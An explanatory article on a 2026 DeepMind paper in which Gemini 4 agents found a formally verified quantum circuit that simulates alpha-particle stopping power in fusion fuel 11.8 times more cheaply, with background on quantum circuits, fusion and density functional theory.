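# The 11.8-fold cheaper quantum circuit for fusion fuel found by Gemini 4 agents

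## The result in brief and the quantum computing terms it uses

In November 2026 Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, the company's quantum computing group, published a quantum circuit that simulates an alpha particle moving through dense hydrogen. Fusion reactions in hydrogen fuel produce alpha particles, which are helium nuclei made of two protons and two neutrons. Fusion researchers want to know the fuel's stopping power, which is the energy an alpha particle loses to the fuel per unit of distance. A large enough quantum computer could calculate it. Teams of AI agents, programs that run on Google's Gemini 4 model and work through long tasks, found the circuit. It needs 11.8 times fewer computing resources than the circuit in the best earlier estimate.

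"Cost" here means spacetime cost, the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of T gates (both terms are explained below). For one run of the simulation, the new circuit reduces this from 5.42 × 10^15 to 4.59 × 10^14, with logical qubits falling from 5,650 to 4,338 and T gates from 9.59 × 10^11 to 1.06 × 10^11. A proof in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs, establishes that the new circuit is correct and has the spacetime cost its designers claim. The figure for the older circuit comes from a published estimate, and no quantum computer has run either circuit.

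Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) present the circuit and the resources it needs in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*. They dated the paper 10 November 2026 and later revised it. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the work on DeepMind's website on 23 November, in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*.

The first abstract gave the fusion saving as 11×, rounded from 10.9, for a circuit with 4,374 logical qubits. The revision has a slightly smaller circuit, with 4,338 logical qubits, and a saving of 11.8×. This figure supersedes the earlier one, and the DeepMind post also uses it.

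The 11.8-fold saving comes from a single benchmark, which simulates one alpha particle and 218 electrons among 216 fixed protons to a set accuracy. The savings of "up to" 11× on scientific applications in the paper's introduction cover three unrelated simulations, of which this fusion benchmark shows the largest saving. The paper's four other results are a circuit for the arcsine function that uses less than a 290th of the resources needed before, a method for parallel search of an unsorted list that needs up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries, a photochemistry simulation that uses 8.22 times fewer resources, and a calculation of energy levels in cytochrome P450, an enzyme that helps break down most medicines, that uses 2.49 times fewer resources.

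### Qubits, physical and logical

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which engineers can build from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, as Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) explains. A qubit can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a superposition of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The amplitudes a and b can be negative or complex, and their squared sizes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and ends the superposition.

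Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. If a computation reaches the same outcome by two routes with equal and opposite amplitudes, that outcome never occurs. Quantum algorithms arrange this interference so that the amplitudes for wrong answers tend to cancel and those for right answers tend to reinforce each other.

A register of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n zeros and ones. The fusion benchmark needs 3,948 qubits just to record the momenta of the moving particles, and 2^3948 has nearly 1,200 digits. No ordinary computer could list that many amplitudes, so nobody can check a circuit of this size by simulating it in full, which is why there is a Lean proof.

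Stray heat, electromagnetic noise and imperfect control disturb the amplitudes of real qubits and cause errors. A computation of a hundred billion steps would accumulate too many errors to give a usable result. Quantum error correction therefore spreads the information of one qubit over many devices, often hundreds, and repeatedly checks them against each other in a way that exposes errors without revealing the stored information. These devices are called physical qubits, and together they form a protected unit called a logical qubit.

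All the qubit counts for the fusion circuit refer to logical qubits. Today's machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, according to Anthropic, but those are physical qubits, so comparing their number with the circuit's 4,338 doesn't show how close the circuit is to being within reach.

### Circuits, Clifford gates and T gates

A gate is a basic operation on one, two or three qubits. A quantum circuit is an ordered list of gates and the qubits each one acts on. It is closer to a program than to a piece of hardware, because the qubits can stay where they are while control equipment applies one gate after another.

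The order has to be fixed because of superposition. An ordinary program can check an intermediate value and skip the steps that do not apply. As Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, a quantum circuit cannot do this with data in superposition, because checking the data would destroy the superposition. The circuit has to contain the gates for every case, so each case adds to the gate count even if it applies to only a few inputs. A circuit may still measure some qubits partway through and use the result to determine which gates come next. Where the fusion circuit does this, Shirobokov and colleagues count the T gates of the branch that uses the most.

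On an error-corrected machine, some gates need far more resources than others. Clifford gates need few. They include the X gate, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩; the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩; and the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1. In the designs the paper assumes, control software can keep track of many Clifford gates instead of performing them, and the machine can absorb the rest into measurements it makes anyway, so the resource estimate doesn't count them.

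Clifford gates alone offer no great advantage over an ordinary computer, which can efficiently simulate any circuit that starts from |0⟩ states and uses only those gates. The full power of quantum computing requires at least one other kind of gate, and the usual choice is the T gate. It leaves |0⟩ unchanged and multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^{iπ/4}, an eighth of a turn in the complex plane.

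This small rotation takes many resources because common error-correcting codes have no direct, protected way to perform it. For each T gate, the machine must first prepare an extra qubit in a high-quality "magic state", which the gate uses up. Preparing these states takes many physical qubits and many rounds of checking, and accounts for most of the overhead of error correction. People who estimate the resources a quantum algorithm needs therefore count T gates and mostly ignore the rest.

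Such estimates also often include the Toffoli gate, which acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third qubit starts at 0, the gate computes the logical AND of the other two, so arithmetic on a quantum computer consists largely of Toffoli gates. Circuit designers build each one from Clifford and T gates. Shirobokov and colleagues count each Toffoli gate as four T gates, which assumes a known method that clears the third qubit afterwards by measuring it. They need this conversion to compare their result with the older fusion estimate, which counts about 2.40 × 10^11 Toffoli gates per run, equivalent to 9.59 × 10^11 T gates.

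### Ancillas

The qubit that receives the AND is an ancilla, a working qubit that starts at zero and that the circuit returns to zero. Ancillas hold carries, intermediate sums and other temporary results. A quantum circuit cannot overwrite these values as an ordinary program would because, unlike measurement, its gates must be reversible, and erasing a value is irreversible.

The circuit also cannot leave scratch results in its ancillas, because they can spoil the computation even if nobody measures them. Suppose a qubit is in an equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. A Hadamard gate makes the two parts interfere, and a measurement then gives 0 every time. If a CNOT gate first copies the qubit's value into an ancilla, the ancilla is 0 in one part of the superposition and 1 in the other. The two parts then no longer lead to the same state, so they cannot interfere. After the same Hadamard gate,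 a measurement of the original qubit gives 0 or 1 with equal chance.

The circuit must therefore "uncompute" its scratch work, usually by running the steps that produced it in reverse. The ancillas stay occupied until then, as Gu and colleagues note, and other parts of the computation need separate qubits. The older fusion estimate uses 5,650 logical qubits, of which 1,702 are ancillas. The new circuit has only 390 ancillas. Both circuits use 3,948 qubits to store the particles, so the entire reduction in qubits comes from the ancillas.

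### Hamiltonians and time evolution

Simulating a physical system requires a rule for how it changes. In quantum mechanics, that rule comes from the Hamiltonian, written H, an operator (in effect a very large matrix) that represents the system's energy. For the fusion benchmark, H has terms for the kinetic energy of the electrons and the alpha particle, and for the electric forces among all the charged particles.

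A system that starts in the state |ψ⟩ is in the state e^{-iHt}|ψ⟩ after a time t (in units where Planck's constant drops out). The operator e^{-iHt} is called the time evolution. It multiplies the amplitude of a state with a definite energy E by e^{-iEt}, so the amplitude rotates in the complex plane at a speed proportional to the energy, but nothing observable changes. In a superposition of two such states with different energies, the amplitudes rotate at different speeds, so the interference between them changes with time. Motion in quantum mechanics is this change in interference, whether an electron's probable position moves or an alpha particle slows down.

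Calculating e^{-iHt} directly is infeasible for a matrix with 2^3948 rows, so a simulation circuit applies a long sequence of gates whose combined effect is close to e^{-iHt}. In the benchmark, the circuit's output must be within a distance of 0.01 of the true evolved state for every starting state that the physics of electrons allows, ignoring an overall phase that no measurement can detect. Any failure to return the ancillas to zero counts towards that distance.

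A run is one execution of the circuit for one evolution time t. A full calculation of one stopping power takes 500 runs, 50 for each of ten evolution times. Runs with longer times need more gates, and the figures of 5.42 × 10^15 and 4.59 × 10^14 are averages over all 500. Multiplying both by 500 gives the totals for the full calculation and leaves their ratio at 11.8.

### Spacetime cost, and why it is not speed

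The spacetime cost of a circuit is Q × 𝒯, where Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment, including ancillas, and 𝒯 is the total number of T gates. A circuit with 100 logical qubits and 1,000 T gates has a spacetime cost of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. It is called a spacetime cost because qubits take up space in the machine and the number of T gates sets the running time, if the machine works through them at a steady rate.

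Multiplying the two counts discourages designs that lower one by greatly raising the other. Designers can usually make this trade, either by storing intermediate results in more ancillas to save gates or by recomputing the results to save ancillas. Minimizing T gates alone would lead to circuits with far too many qubits, while minimizing qubits alone would lead to excessive recomputation.

Spacetime cost is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a saving comes from fewer qubits or fewer T gates. Compared with the earlier example of 100 qubits and 1,000 T gates, a circuit with 50 qubits and 1,000 T gates has half the spacetime cost and takes just as long. A circuit with 25 qubits and 2,000 T gates also has half the spacetime cost, but takes twice as long.

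The new fusion circuit reduces the number of T gates by a factor of about 9 and the number of logical qubits by a factor of 1.30, which together lower the spacetime cost by a factor of 11.8. On a machine that performs T gates at a steady rate, the new circuit would take about a ninth of the time, not a twelfth. A machine with enough extra equipment to prepare magic states in parallel could perform many T gates at once, and its running time would then depend on the longest chain of T gates that must run one after another. The spacetime cost does not measure the length of that chain.

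The announcement blurs this distinction, starting with "faster" in its title. It is careful about the fusion circuit, describing computing cost as "a metric that combines required qubits and operations", according to らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), a Japanese news item that reproduces sentences from the post. For arcsine, however, the same item quotes "a 290x speedup", although 290 is a ratio of spacetime costs. Shirobokov and colleagues put the older arcsine circuit at no fewer than 440,576 T gates on 245 qubits and the new one at 3,698 T gates on 100 qubits. The number of T gates therefore fell by a factor of about 119, and the reduction in qubits accounts for the rest of the improvement.

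## Alpha-particle stopping power and why fusion research needs it

### Inertial confinement fusion

In inertial confinement fusion, a laser or another driver compresses a small amount of hydrogen fuel so strongly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons respectively. A deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus fuse to form an alpha particle and a neutron, releasing 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV and the alpha particle 3.5 MeV.

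At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays. The X-rays heat the surface of a fuel capsule about two millimeters across. Material blasts off the surface and drives the rest of the capsule inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket. At the end of the implosion, a hot spot forms inside a shell of denser, colder fuel. Only inertia holds the fuel together for about a ten-billionth of a second.

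During that time the hot spot loses energy through radiation, heat conduction and expansion. Most of the neutrons escape because they have no electric charge, but the alpha particles are charged, so they disturb the electrons they pass, slow down and heat the fuel. Ignition happens when this heating outweighs the losses. The fuel then gets hotter and reacts faster, which produces more alpha particles, and the burn spreads into the colder fuel. If the alpha particles deposit too little of their energy in the fuel, the reactions die out.

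Researchers at the facility now achieve ignition repeatedly. According to the American Physical Society's *Lighting a Star on Earth* (2025), they consistently produce plasmas in which self-heating from fusion dominates. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which runs the facility, reports in its annual report (2026) a record of 8.6 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, set on April 7, 2025. Alpha particles carried about 1.7 MJ of that output. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, called the target gain, was 4.13. This ratio excludes the electricity that powers the laser, which far exceeds the energy of the light, so a power plant would need a much higher gain.

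The facility has since had to run at lower energy because of damage to its optics, according to its director, Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*. The annual report gives the temporary limit as 1.9 MJ, down from 2.2 MJ. In April 2026 NNSA (2026), the US agency that oversees the laboratory, approved an upgrade of the laser. The laboratory plans to reach 2.6 MJ, which it expects will make fusion yields above 30 MJ possible.

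### Stopping power as a slope

If E is the alpha particle's kinetic energy and x is the distance it has traveled, the fuel's stopping power is

S = −dE/dx

On a graph of energy lost against distance traveled, S is the slope of the line.

Suppose, in round numbers chosen for illustration, that an alpha particle starts with 3.5 MeV and loses 0.2 MeV in each micrometer of fuel it crosses. The fuel's stopping power is then 0.2 MeV per micrometer. At that rate the particle would stop after 17.5 micrometers, so a layer of fuel 20 micrometers thick would absorb all its energy. With half the stopping power, the same layer would absorb only 2 MeV, and the particle would leave with the other 1.5 MeV.

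Energy divided by distance is a force, so *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023) defines stopping power as the average force that the material exerts on the particle. The older quantum circuit comes from this paper, which also explains why fusion researchers would want one.

In a real material the slope changes as the particle slows down. A very fast particle passes each electron too quickly to transfer much energy. As it slows, it transfers more, until the stopping power reaches a maximum called the Bragg peak. At velocities below the peak, the electrons have time to adjust to the particle as it passes, and the stopping power falls. The peak lies at a velocity of around one atomic unit, or about 2,200 kilometers per second, according to *Nonlinear effects in light-ion stopping powers* (Kononov, Hentschel and colleagues,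 2025). An alpha particle from fusion starts at about six times that velocity. As it slows to rest, it passes through the whole range and deposits most of its energy at the relatively low velocities near the peak.

The force also varies over atomic distances, since it spikes whenever the particle passes close to a nucleus and the electrons around it. A calculation therefore has to average over a long enough path. Kononov, Nguyen and Baczewski (2025), in *Real-time time-dependent density functional theory for high-energy density physics*, show how this works for a proton moving through dense carbon. They add up the force along the path to get the total energy lost, W(x), and fit a straight line to it:

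W(x) ≈ Sx + W(0)

The stopping power is the slope of a line fitted to the data, excluding the first 0.4 nanometers, where the electrons are still responding to the proton's sudden start. The quantum method also fits a slope, using the alpha particle's kinetic energy at ten different times.

### Warm dense matter and the shortage of measurements

The fuel passes through a state called warm dense matter on its way to ignition, with densities and temperatures between those of a solid and a hot plasma. The fusion benchmark uses hydrogen at one gram per cubic centimeter, more than ten times the density of frozen hydrogen. Rubin and colleagues also study deuterium at ten grams per cubic centimeter, and their test calculations for it use a temperature of one electronvolt, or about 11,300 degrees Celsius. Similar conditions exist inside giant planets.

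Warm dense matter is difficult to describe because the usual simplifications fail. Physicists can treat heat as a minor correction in a cold solid, where electrons fill the lowest available energy levels, and can do the same with the forces between particles in a hot, thin plasma, where the particles move almost freely. In warm dense matter, heat, electric forces and the quantum rule that keeps electrons out of each other's states all matter about equally, so none of them is a minor correction. Rubin and colleagues note that, depending on the target and the driver, large parts of the target can spend most of their time in this state.

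Physicists have measured the stopping powers of ordinary materials for decades and published them in tables. Each measurement needs a uniform sample, a beam of particles with nearly the same energy, and a detector that can resolve a small energy loss. A metal foil stays in place, so physicists can repeat the measurement as many times as they like.

Warm dense matter has to be made at a specialized facility, often with powerful lasers, and each sample soon flies apart. The facility can produce far fewer samples in a day than an ordinary beam experiment can. Researchers must determine the sample's temperature and density at the same time as the particle's energy loss. They measure the total loss across the sample and must then convert it into a rate, even though the sample is rarely uniform. An experiment usually covers only a narrow range of velocities, temperatures and densities. Rubin and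 colleagues point to three notable measurements, two published in 2015 and one in 2022, and expect theory to remain the main source of stopping powers because a comprehensive set of measurements would be so expensive.

### Four kinds of classical model

Fusion researchers simulate implosions with radiation-hydrodynamics codes, which treat the target as a fluid that emits and absorbs radiation. These codes need a stopping power for every combination of density, temperature and alpha-particle velocity that occurs. The model that supplies it must be fast enough to fill large tables in advance or to run inside the code. Rubin and colleagues sort the available models into four categories, of which only the first is too slow.

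First-principles models include many individual atoms and follow the electrons as the charged particle moves among them, so they can capture the effects of passing close to a nucleus and of the atoms' irregular arrangement on the stopping power. In practice, they still simplify how electrons influence each other and usually treat the nuclei as classical particles.

Average-atom models calculate the electrons around one typical atom and replace all the other atoms with an averaged environment, so they miss how surroundings differ from atom to atom. Electron-gas models simplify further by spreading the positive charge of the nuclei evenly through space. Theorists can study such a gas very accurately, and some of these models provide high-quality reference data, but they contain no individual nuclei for the electrons to scatter from or bind to.

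Classical and semiclassical models treat stopping largely as a series of collisions between charged particles, and either leave out quantum effects or add them as corrections. This approach suits a hot, thin plasma but is less reliable in warm dense matter, where quantum effects are strong and many particles interact at once.

Because so few measurements exist, researchers often check the fast models against slower first-principles calculations. They run these calculations for a few materials and conditions, compare the results with the fast model's, and adjust the fast model's assumptions or parameters. They then use the fast model for all the conditions in between.

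Kononov, Hentschel and colleagues provide a recent example. Many fast models assume that the electrons respond in proportion to the passing particle's charge, Z. The force their disturbance exerts on each unit of the particle's charge is then also proportional to Z, so the stopping power is proportional to Z². An alpha particle has twice the charge of a proton, so it should lose energy four times as fast at the same velocity.

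The team tested this with first-principles calculations for warm dense aluminum and carbon. The factor was about four at high velocities but smaller near and below the Bragg peak, and for slow particles in aluminum the two stopping powers were nearly equal. One reason is that a slow alpha particle captures electrons from the material, which cancel part of its charge. The effects the Z² rule leaves out changed stopping powers by about 10% near and below the peak, where alpha particles deposit most of their energy.

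Kononov and colleagues also simulated an imaginary particle with a hundredth of a proton's charge to find out where one fast model went wrong. Such a particle disturbs the electrons so weakly that the Z² rule should hold. The fast model closely matched the first-principles result for this particle, so it described the carbon well, and most of its error for real particles came from the Z² rule. A simple correction for captured electrons reproduced some of the trends, but its best-fitting parameters varied with material and density, and the team did not find a correction that works everywhere.

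These results have numerical errors, some as large as the effect. In aluminum, the choice of time step alone could change the stopping power of the slowest alpha particles by up to 14%, and a simplified treatment of the alpha particle's charge may have lowered the results by about 15%. The carbon calculations that include every electron avoid this simplification and show the same departure from the Z² rule.

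### The cost and error of density functional theory

All these calculations use time-dependent density functional theory (TDDFT), the leading first-principles method for stopping power in warm dense matter. An exact calculation would have to track the joint quantum state of all the electrons, which grows exponentially in size with the number of electrons. TDDFT instead tracks the electron density, a single number for each point in space at each moment.

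To calculate the density, a TDDFT program simulates a set of fictitious electrons that do not interact directly. Each one moves in an effective potential with three parts:

V = V_ext + V_H + V_XC

V_ext is the potential of the nuclei and the moving particle. V_H is the repulsion from the electron cloud as a whole. V_XC, the exchange-correlation potential, must account for all the quantum effects that V_H leaves out, including the tendency of individual electrons to stay apart.

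TDDFT would in principle give the exact density if V_XC were correct. Nobody knows the correct V_XC in general, so programs approximate it. The usual formulas calculate V_XC at each point from the density there, and sometimes also from how steeply the density changes around that point. They use only the present density, although the exact V_XC also depends on earlier densities.

This makes the error hard to bound. With a finer grid, a shorter time step or more atoms, the calculation may converge, but only to the answer for the approximate V_XC. No practical setting brings V_XC steadily closer to the exact one, so physicists cannot tell from the calculation how much error remains. Specialists call such a method "not systematically improvable". Measurements could reveal the error, but very few exist for warm dense matter. Any error in TDDFT can also pass into the faster models that researchers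 calibrate with it. A quantum computer would simulate the joint state of the electrons directly and would not need V_XC for their motion.

TDDFT also takes a lot of computing time. Rubin and colleagues write that researchers spend at least hundreds of millions of CPU hours (one processor working for one hour) a year on first-principles stopping powers in warm dense matter. They itemize only the usage of two of the paper's own authors, who in their latest year had 14 days on a machine with about 300,000 processors. That comes to roughly 100 million CPU hours, or about 11,500 years on a single processor. The higher figure presumably includes other groups.

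The carbon calculations take a long time because the simulated particle travels eight nanometers in about 8,000 steps, and at each step the program updates nearly 600 electron orbitals spread over 125 atoms. Every new velocity requires another simulation. Higher temperatures require more orbitals, and lower densities require a larger simulation box. For aluminum, Kononov, Hentschel and colleagues decided against reducing the numerical error further because doing so would have taken about half a day on the entire Crossroads supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

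According to the *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (2025), TDDFT agrees with measured stopping powers better than the other models in the comparison, and two versions of it agree closely with each other under the conditions that experiments have reached so far. The *Roadmap* also reports that calculations still disagree about how stopping power changes as the temperature rises. TDDFT may therefore be quite accurate where there are measurements, but its accuracy is much less clear under other conditions, which are the ones where fusion researchers most need it.

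Kononov and colleagues reviewed the method in November 2025 and described several possible improvements. Graphics processors and machine learning could make the calculations faster, and newer formulas for V_XC take temperature into account. Their effect on predictions for warm dense matter remains largely unexplored, and no practical V_XC yet includes the density's history.

A year later, Shirobokov and colleagues write that no classical method for these dynamics is both efficient and systematically improvable. The works they cite for this date from 2013 to 2024, but the 2025 review supports the same conclusion. The two sources are not fully independent, because Kononov and Baczewski, who wrote the review with Nguyen, also helped write the original quantum proposal. They also specialize in the classical calculations, so they know the limits of TDDFT from their own work.

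### What the circuit simulates and what it leaves out

The fusion circuit simulates one small part of this problem. Its particles occupy a box about 0.7 nanometers wide. The longest of the ten evolution times in the calculation by Rubin and colleagues is about 0.24 femtoseconds, or 0.24 millionths of a billionth of a second. A fuel capsule is millions of times wider than the box, and its implosion lasts several billionths of a second.

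The simulation starts with the alpha particle already moving at a chosen velocity and does not include the fusion reaction. The circuit simulates how the alpha particle and the electrons affect each other. The protons stay fixed, so they cannot recoil and absorb energy, and the result is the electronic stopping power, the part that comes from energy lost to electrons. Rubin and colleagues consider fixed nuclei a reasonable approximation unless the nuclei's own thermal motion is about as fast as the alpha particle, which would require temperatures well above those of warm dense matter.

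The benchmark also uses ordinary hydrogen in place of deuterium and tritium. This does not change how nuclei that cannot move affect the electrons, because that effect depends only on their charge and position, and all three nuclei have the same charge. The same arrangement of nuclei would represent a deuterium–tritium mixture with a density of about 2.5 grams per cubic centimeter.

The circuit does not simulate a whole implosion, a reactor, or the plasma in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot fuel with magnetic fields. *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a separate Gemini 4 result from October 2026, which concerns those magnetic fields and not stopping power.

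Even for inertial confinement, stopping power is only one of many inputs. An implosion code also needs data on how the fuel's pressure depends on its density and temperature, how well the fuel conducts heat and electricity, and how it absorbs radiation. The shape and quality of the capsule matter too. The record shot of April 2025 produced 8.6 MJ with a target design that had earlier produced 5 MJ at a gain of 2.4. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory attributes the increase to a better-made target and improved delivery of the laser light. A more accurate stopping power would not have produced either improvement, but it could make predictions of how such a target burns more reliable.

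## The earlier quantum method and what it would cost

Rubin and colleagues posted their quantum method as a preprint in 2023 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2024. DeepMind uses the estimate in the published version as the baseline for its saving. Current hardware is still very far from what the calculation needs, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Google unleash new possibilities in quantum computing*.

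The quantum computer prepares the electrons and the alpha particle, simulates their motion for a set time, and measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy. After many runs, an ordinary computer fits a line to the energies.

### Preparing the electrons and the alpha particle

Ideally, the electrons would start in the exact thermal state for the fuel's temperature, but theorists believe that preparing such a state is exponentially hard in general, even for a quantum computer. Rubin and colleagues instead start from a version of density functional theory for matter at a fixed temperature. An ordinary computer uses this theory to calculate single-electron states, called orbitals, and the probability that an electron occupies each one.

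For each run, the ordinary computer draws a new set of occupied orbitals at random according to these probabilities, with one orbital for each electron. The quantum computer then prepares the electrons in those orbitals, in a combined state that obeys the rule that no two electrons can share an orbital. The average over many runs reflects the temperature. A TDDFT program has to follow more orbitals at higher temperatures, but the quantum computer handles only as many as there are electrons at any temperature.

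An approximate exchange-correlation potential therefore still affects the result, through the starting state. Rubin and colleagues point out that the approximation is often excellent where researchers can also run path integral Monte Carlo, a more exact method. However, a finer grid or a longer circuit would not remove the approximation.

The alpha particle starts as a wave packet, a state spread over a small range of momenta around a chosen average. The width of this range, σ_k, is a compromise. A wide range makes the measured kinetic energy vary a lot from run to run. A narrow range spreads the particle's charge over more space, because of the uncertainty principle, and weakens its pull on nearby electrons. Confining the particle to the true size of a nucleus, about 10^-5 bohr, would require a σ_k of about 10^5 atomic units and make the measurements far too noisy. (One bohr, the atomic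 unit of length, is 0.053 nanometers.)

Rubin and colleagues use σ_k = 6, which spreads the charge over about a sixth of a bohr. They could not derive a useful mathematical bound on the resulting error, so they used TDDFT calculations for a proton in dense deuterium to find how finely a simulation has to resolve the particle's position. From these calculations, they expect σ_k values between 5 and 10 to work for light particles in this kind of fuel.

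### Simulating the motion and measuring the energy

Classical programs usually keep the charged particle at a constant velocity and calculate the force on it. Because the particle's position follows a fixed schedule, the Hamiltonian for the electrons changes with time. This makes little difference to a classical program, but a quantum computer would need a more complicated algorithm. Rubin and colleagues therefore treat the alpha particle as a quantum particle that can slow down. The Hamiltonian then stays the same, and the extra particle takes only 24 qubits to store.

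Those 24 qubits also hold all the information the measurement needs. Rubin and colleagues avoided measuring the force directly because simple estimates of forces are unreliable. They also tested measuring the energy gained by the electrons, which should equal the energy lost by the alpha particle, but this needed about ten times as many samples for similar precision.

The ten evolution times range from 1 to 10 atomic units, where one unit is 0.024 femtoseconds. The slope of the fitted line gives the energy lost per unit of time, and dividing that rate by the particle's velocity gives the stopping power.

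Each run ends with a single measurement, whose result is random because the wave packet contains many momenta. The simplest remedy is to average many runs, but the error falls only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Rubin and colleagues compared this with an algorithm by Kothari and O'Donnell whose error is inversely proportional to the number of simulated evolutions. That algorithm has to join many evolutions together in one long circuit and adds further operations. At the precision they wanted, averaging needed slightly fewer operations. They expect Kothari and O'Donnell's algorithm to need fewer where higher precision is necessary, for example at or below the Bragg peak.

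The figure of 50 runs for each time comes from numerical experiments. Rubin and colleagues took the particle's path from a TDDFT calculation, drew random energies from a wave packet following that path, and checked how well the fitted slope recovered the stopping power. They needed 10 to 1,000 samples, with more for faster particles, and expected 10 to 100 to be enough in practice. They describe 50 to 100 as the lowest number they considered.

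Fifty measurements look too few for the fusion benchmark. The alpha particle moves at about 4 atomic units of velocity, and its energy varies between measurements by roughly the velocity times σ_k, which is 4 × 6 = 24 hartree (one hartree, the atomic unit of energy, is 27.2 electronvolts). Averaging 50 measurements reduces this to 24/√50, or about 3.4 hartree, whereas Rubin and colleagues aim for about 0.1 hartree at each time. More runs would not change the 11.8-fold saving, but they would increase the total computation needed for a usable estimate of stopping power.

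### The benchmark system

The benchmark system is electrically neutral because its 218 electrons balance the 216 fixed protons and the alpha particle's two positive charges. The alpha particle moves at 4 atomic units, or nearly 9,000 kilometers per second. Its kinetic energy at that speed is about 1.6 MeV, a little less than half of what it has when a fusion reaction produces it.

The particles move in a cube with sides of 13.4 bohr. The cube is periodic, so a particle that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. In the longest run, the alpha particle travels about 40 bohr and crosses the cube three times. Rubin and colleagues choose its direction to limit errors from the cube's small size.

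The circuit stores each particle's momentum as three whole numbers, one for each direction. An electron gets six qubits per direction, one for the sign and five for the size, which cover the values from −31 to 31. This gives 63 values in each direction, compared with 53 in the classical calculation that the benchmark follows. The alpha particle gets eight qubits per direction, which cover −127 to 127. Its actual momentum is far larger, but the circuit stores only the difference from the starting average. The number of qubits needed to store the particles is therefore

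3 × (218 × 6 + 8) = 3,948.

Finer resolution takes few extra qubits. Doubling the range of momenta in every direction would add only one qubit per direction, or three per particle, but would give each electron about eight times as many possible momenta.

### The Hamiltonian as a weighted sum

A quantum circuit cannot apply the Hamiltonian directly. Gates preserve the total probability, and multiplying a state by its energy does not. The standard solution is to write H as a sum of operations that gates can perform, each with a weight:

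H = α₁H₁ + α₂H₂ + α₃H₃ + …

The sum of the absolute weights is called λ:

λ = |α₁| + |α₂| + |α₃| + …

A one-qubit example is H = 3Z + X, where X swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩ and Z reverses the sign of the amplitude of |1⟩. The weights are 3 and 1, so λ = 4. The circuit prepares an ancilla in a superposition in which 0 has probability 3/4 and 1 has probability 1/4. It applies Z to the qubit if the ancilla is 0 and X if the ancilla is 1, and then reverses the preparation. In the part of the superposition where the ancilla returns to 0, the effect on the qubit is (3/4)Z + (1/4)X, which is H/4.

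The general procedure works the same way and always produces H/λ. A walk step is this procedure followed by a reflection, which reverses the sign of every part of the superposition in which the ancillas are not all zero. The reflection keeps those parts useful, so the circuit doesn't have to measure the ancillas and start again whenever they fail to return to zero.

### Why the number of walk steps grows as λt

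Each walk step rotates the amplitude of a state with energy E by an angle θ, where sin θ = E/λ. (The ancillas introduce a second set of states, which rotate by π − θ.) When E is much smaller than λ, θ is close to E/λ. Simulating a time t requires a rotation by Et, so the circuit needs about Et ÷ (E/λ) = λt walk steps. E cancels, so the same number of steps works for every state.

This is only approximate because θ is not exactly proportional to E. Low and Chuang solved the problem in *Optimal Hamiltonian Simulation by Quantum Signal Processing* (2016). They put a rotation of one extra qubit between each walk step and the next, and an ordinary computer calculates the angles of these rotations beforehand. With the right angles, the whole sequence acts as a chosen polynomial of the walk step. The polynomial comes from cutting off the series

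e^{-iλt sin θ} = Σ J_k(λt) e^{-ikθ},

in which k runs over all whole numbers and the coefficients J_k are Bessel functions. The left side is the desired evolution, since λ sin θ = E. On the right, e^{-ikθ} corresponds to k walk steps, forwards or backwards. The coefficients become negligible soon after k passes λt, so the circuit needs only slightly more than λt steps, even for high accuracy.

Low and Chuang also showed that no method that accesses the Hamiltonian in this general way can achieve a better trade-off between evolution time and error, so further large savings have to come from a smaller λ or a walk step that uses fewer operations.

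Quantum signal processing originally needed about twice as many steps as this, because in each step the extra qubit controlled whether to apply the walk step or do nothing. *Doubling Efficiency of Hamiltonian Simulation via Generalized Quantum Signal Processing* (Berry, Motlagh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the qubit to select a step forwards or a step backwards. This doubles the difference between the two options, so half as many steps are enough. Reversing a walk step takes almost no extra computation in most applications, because the circuit only needs to control the reflections on the ancillas.

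### What makes λ so large

For the fusion benchmark, λ is 1,744,784 hartree. Most of it comes from the electric forces.

In a description based on momentum, two charged particles interact by exchanging momentum, with one gaining what the other loses. The Hamiltonian has a term for every possible exchange. Two electron momenta between −31 and 31 can differ by up to 62 in each direction, so there are nearly two million possible exchanges. An exchange ν, made up of three whole numbers, has the weight

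1/(πL|ν|²),

where L is the width of the cube. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, these weights add up to 22.53 hartree for each pair of electrons. They add up to the same amount for each electron and proton, because a fixed proton can absorb momentum without moving.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Contribution to λ (hartree) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron–proton | 218 × 216 = 47,088 | 1.06 × 10^6 |
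| Electron–electron | 218 × 217 ÷ 2 = 23,653 | 5.33 × 10^5 |

Together these pairs supply 91.4% of λ. Everything else, including kinetic energy and the forces on the alpha particle, supplies the remaining 8.6%.

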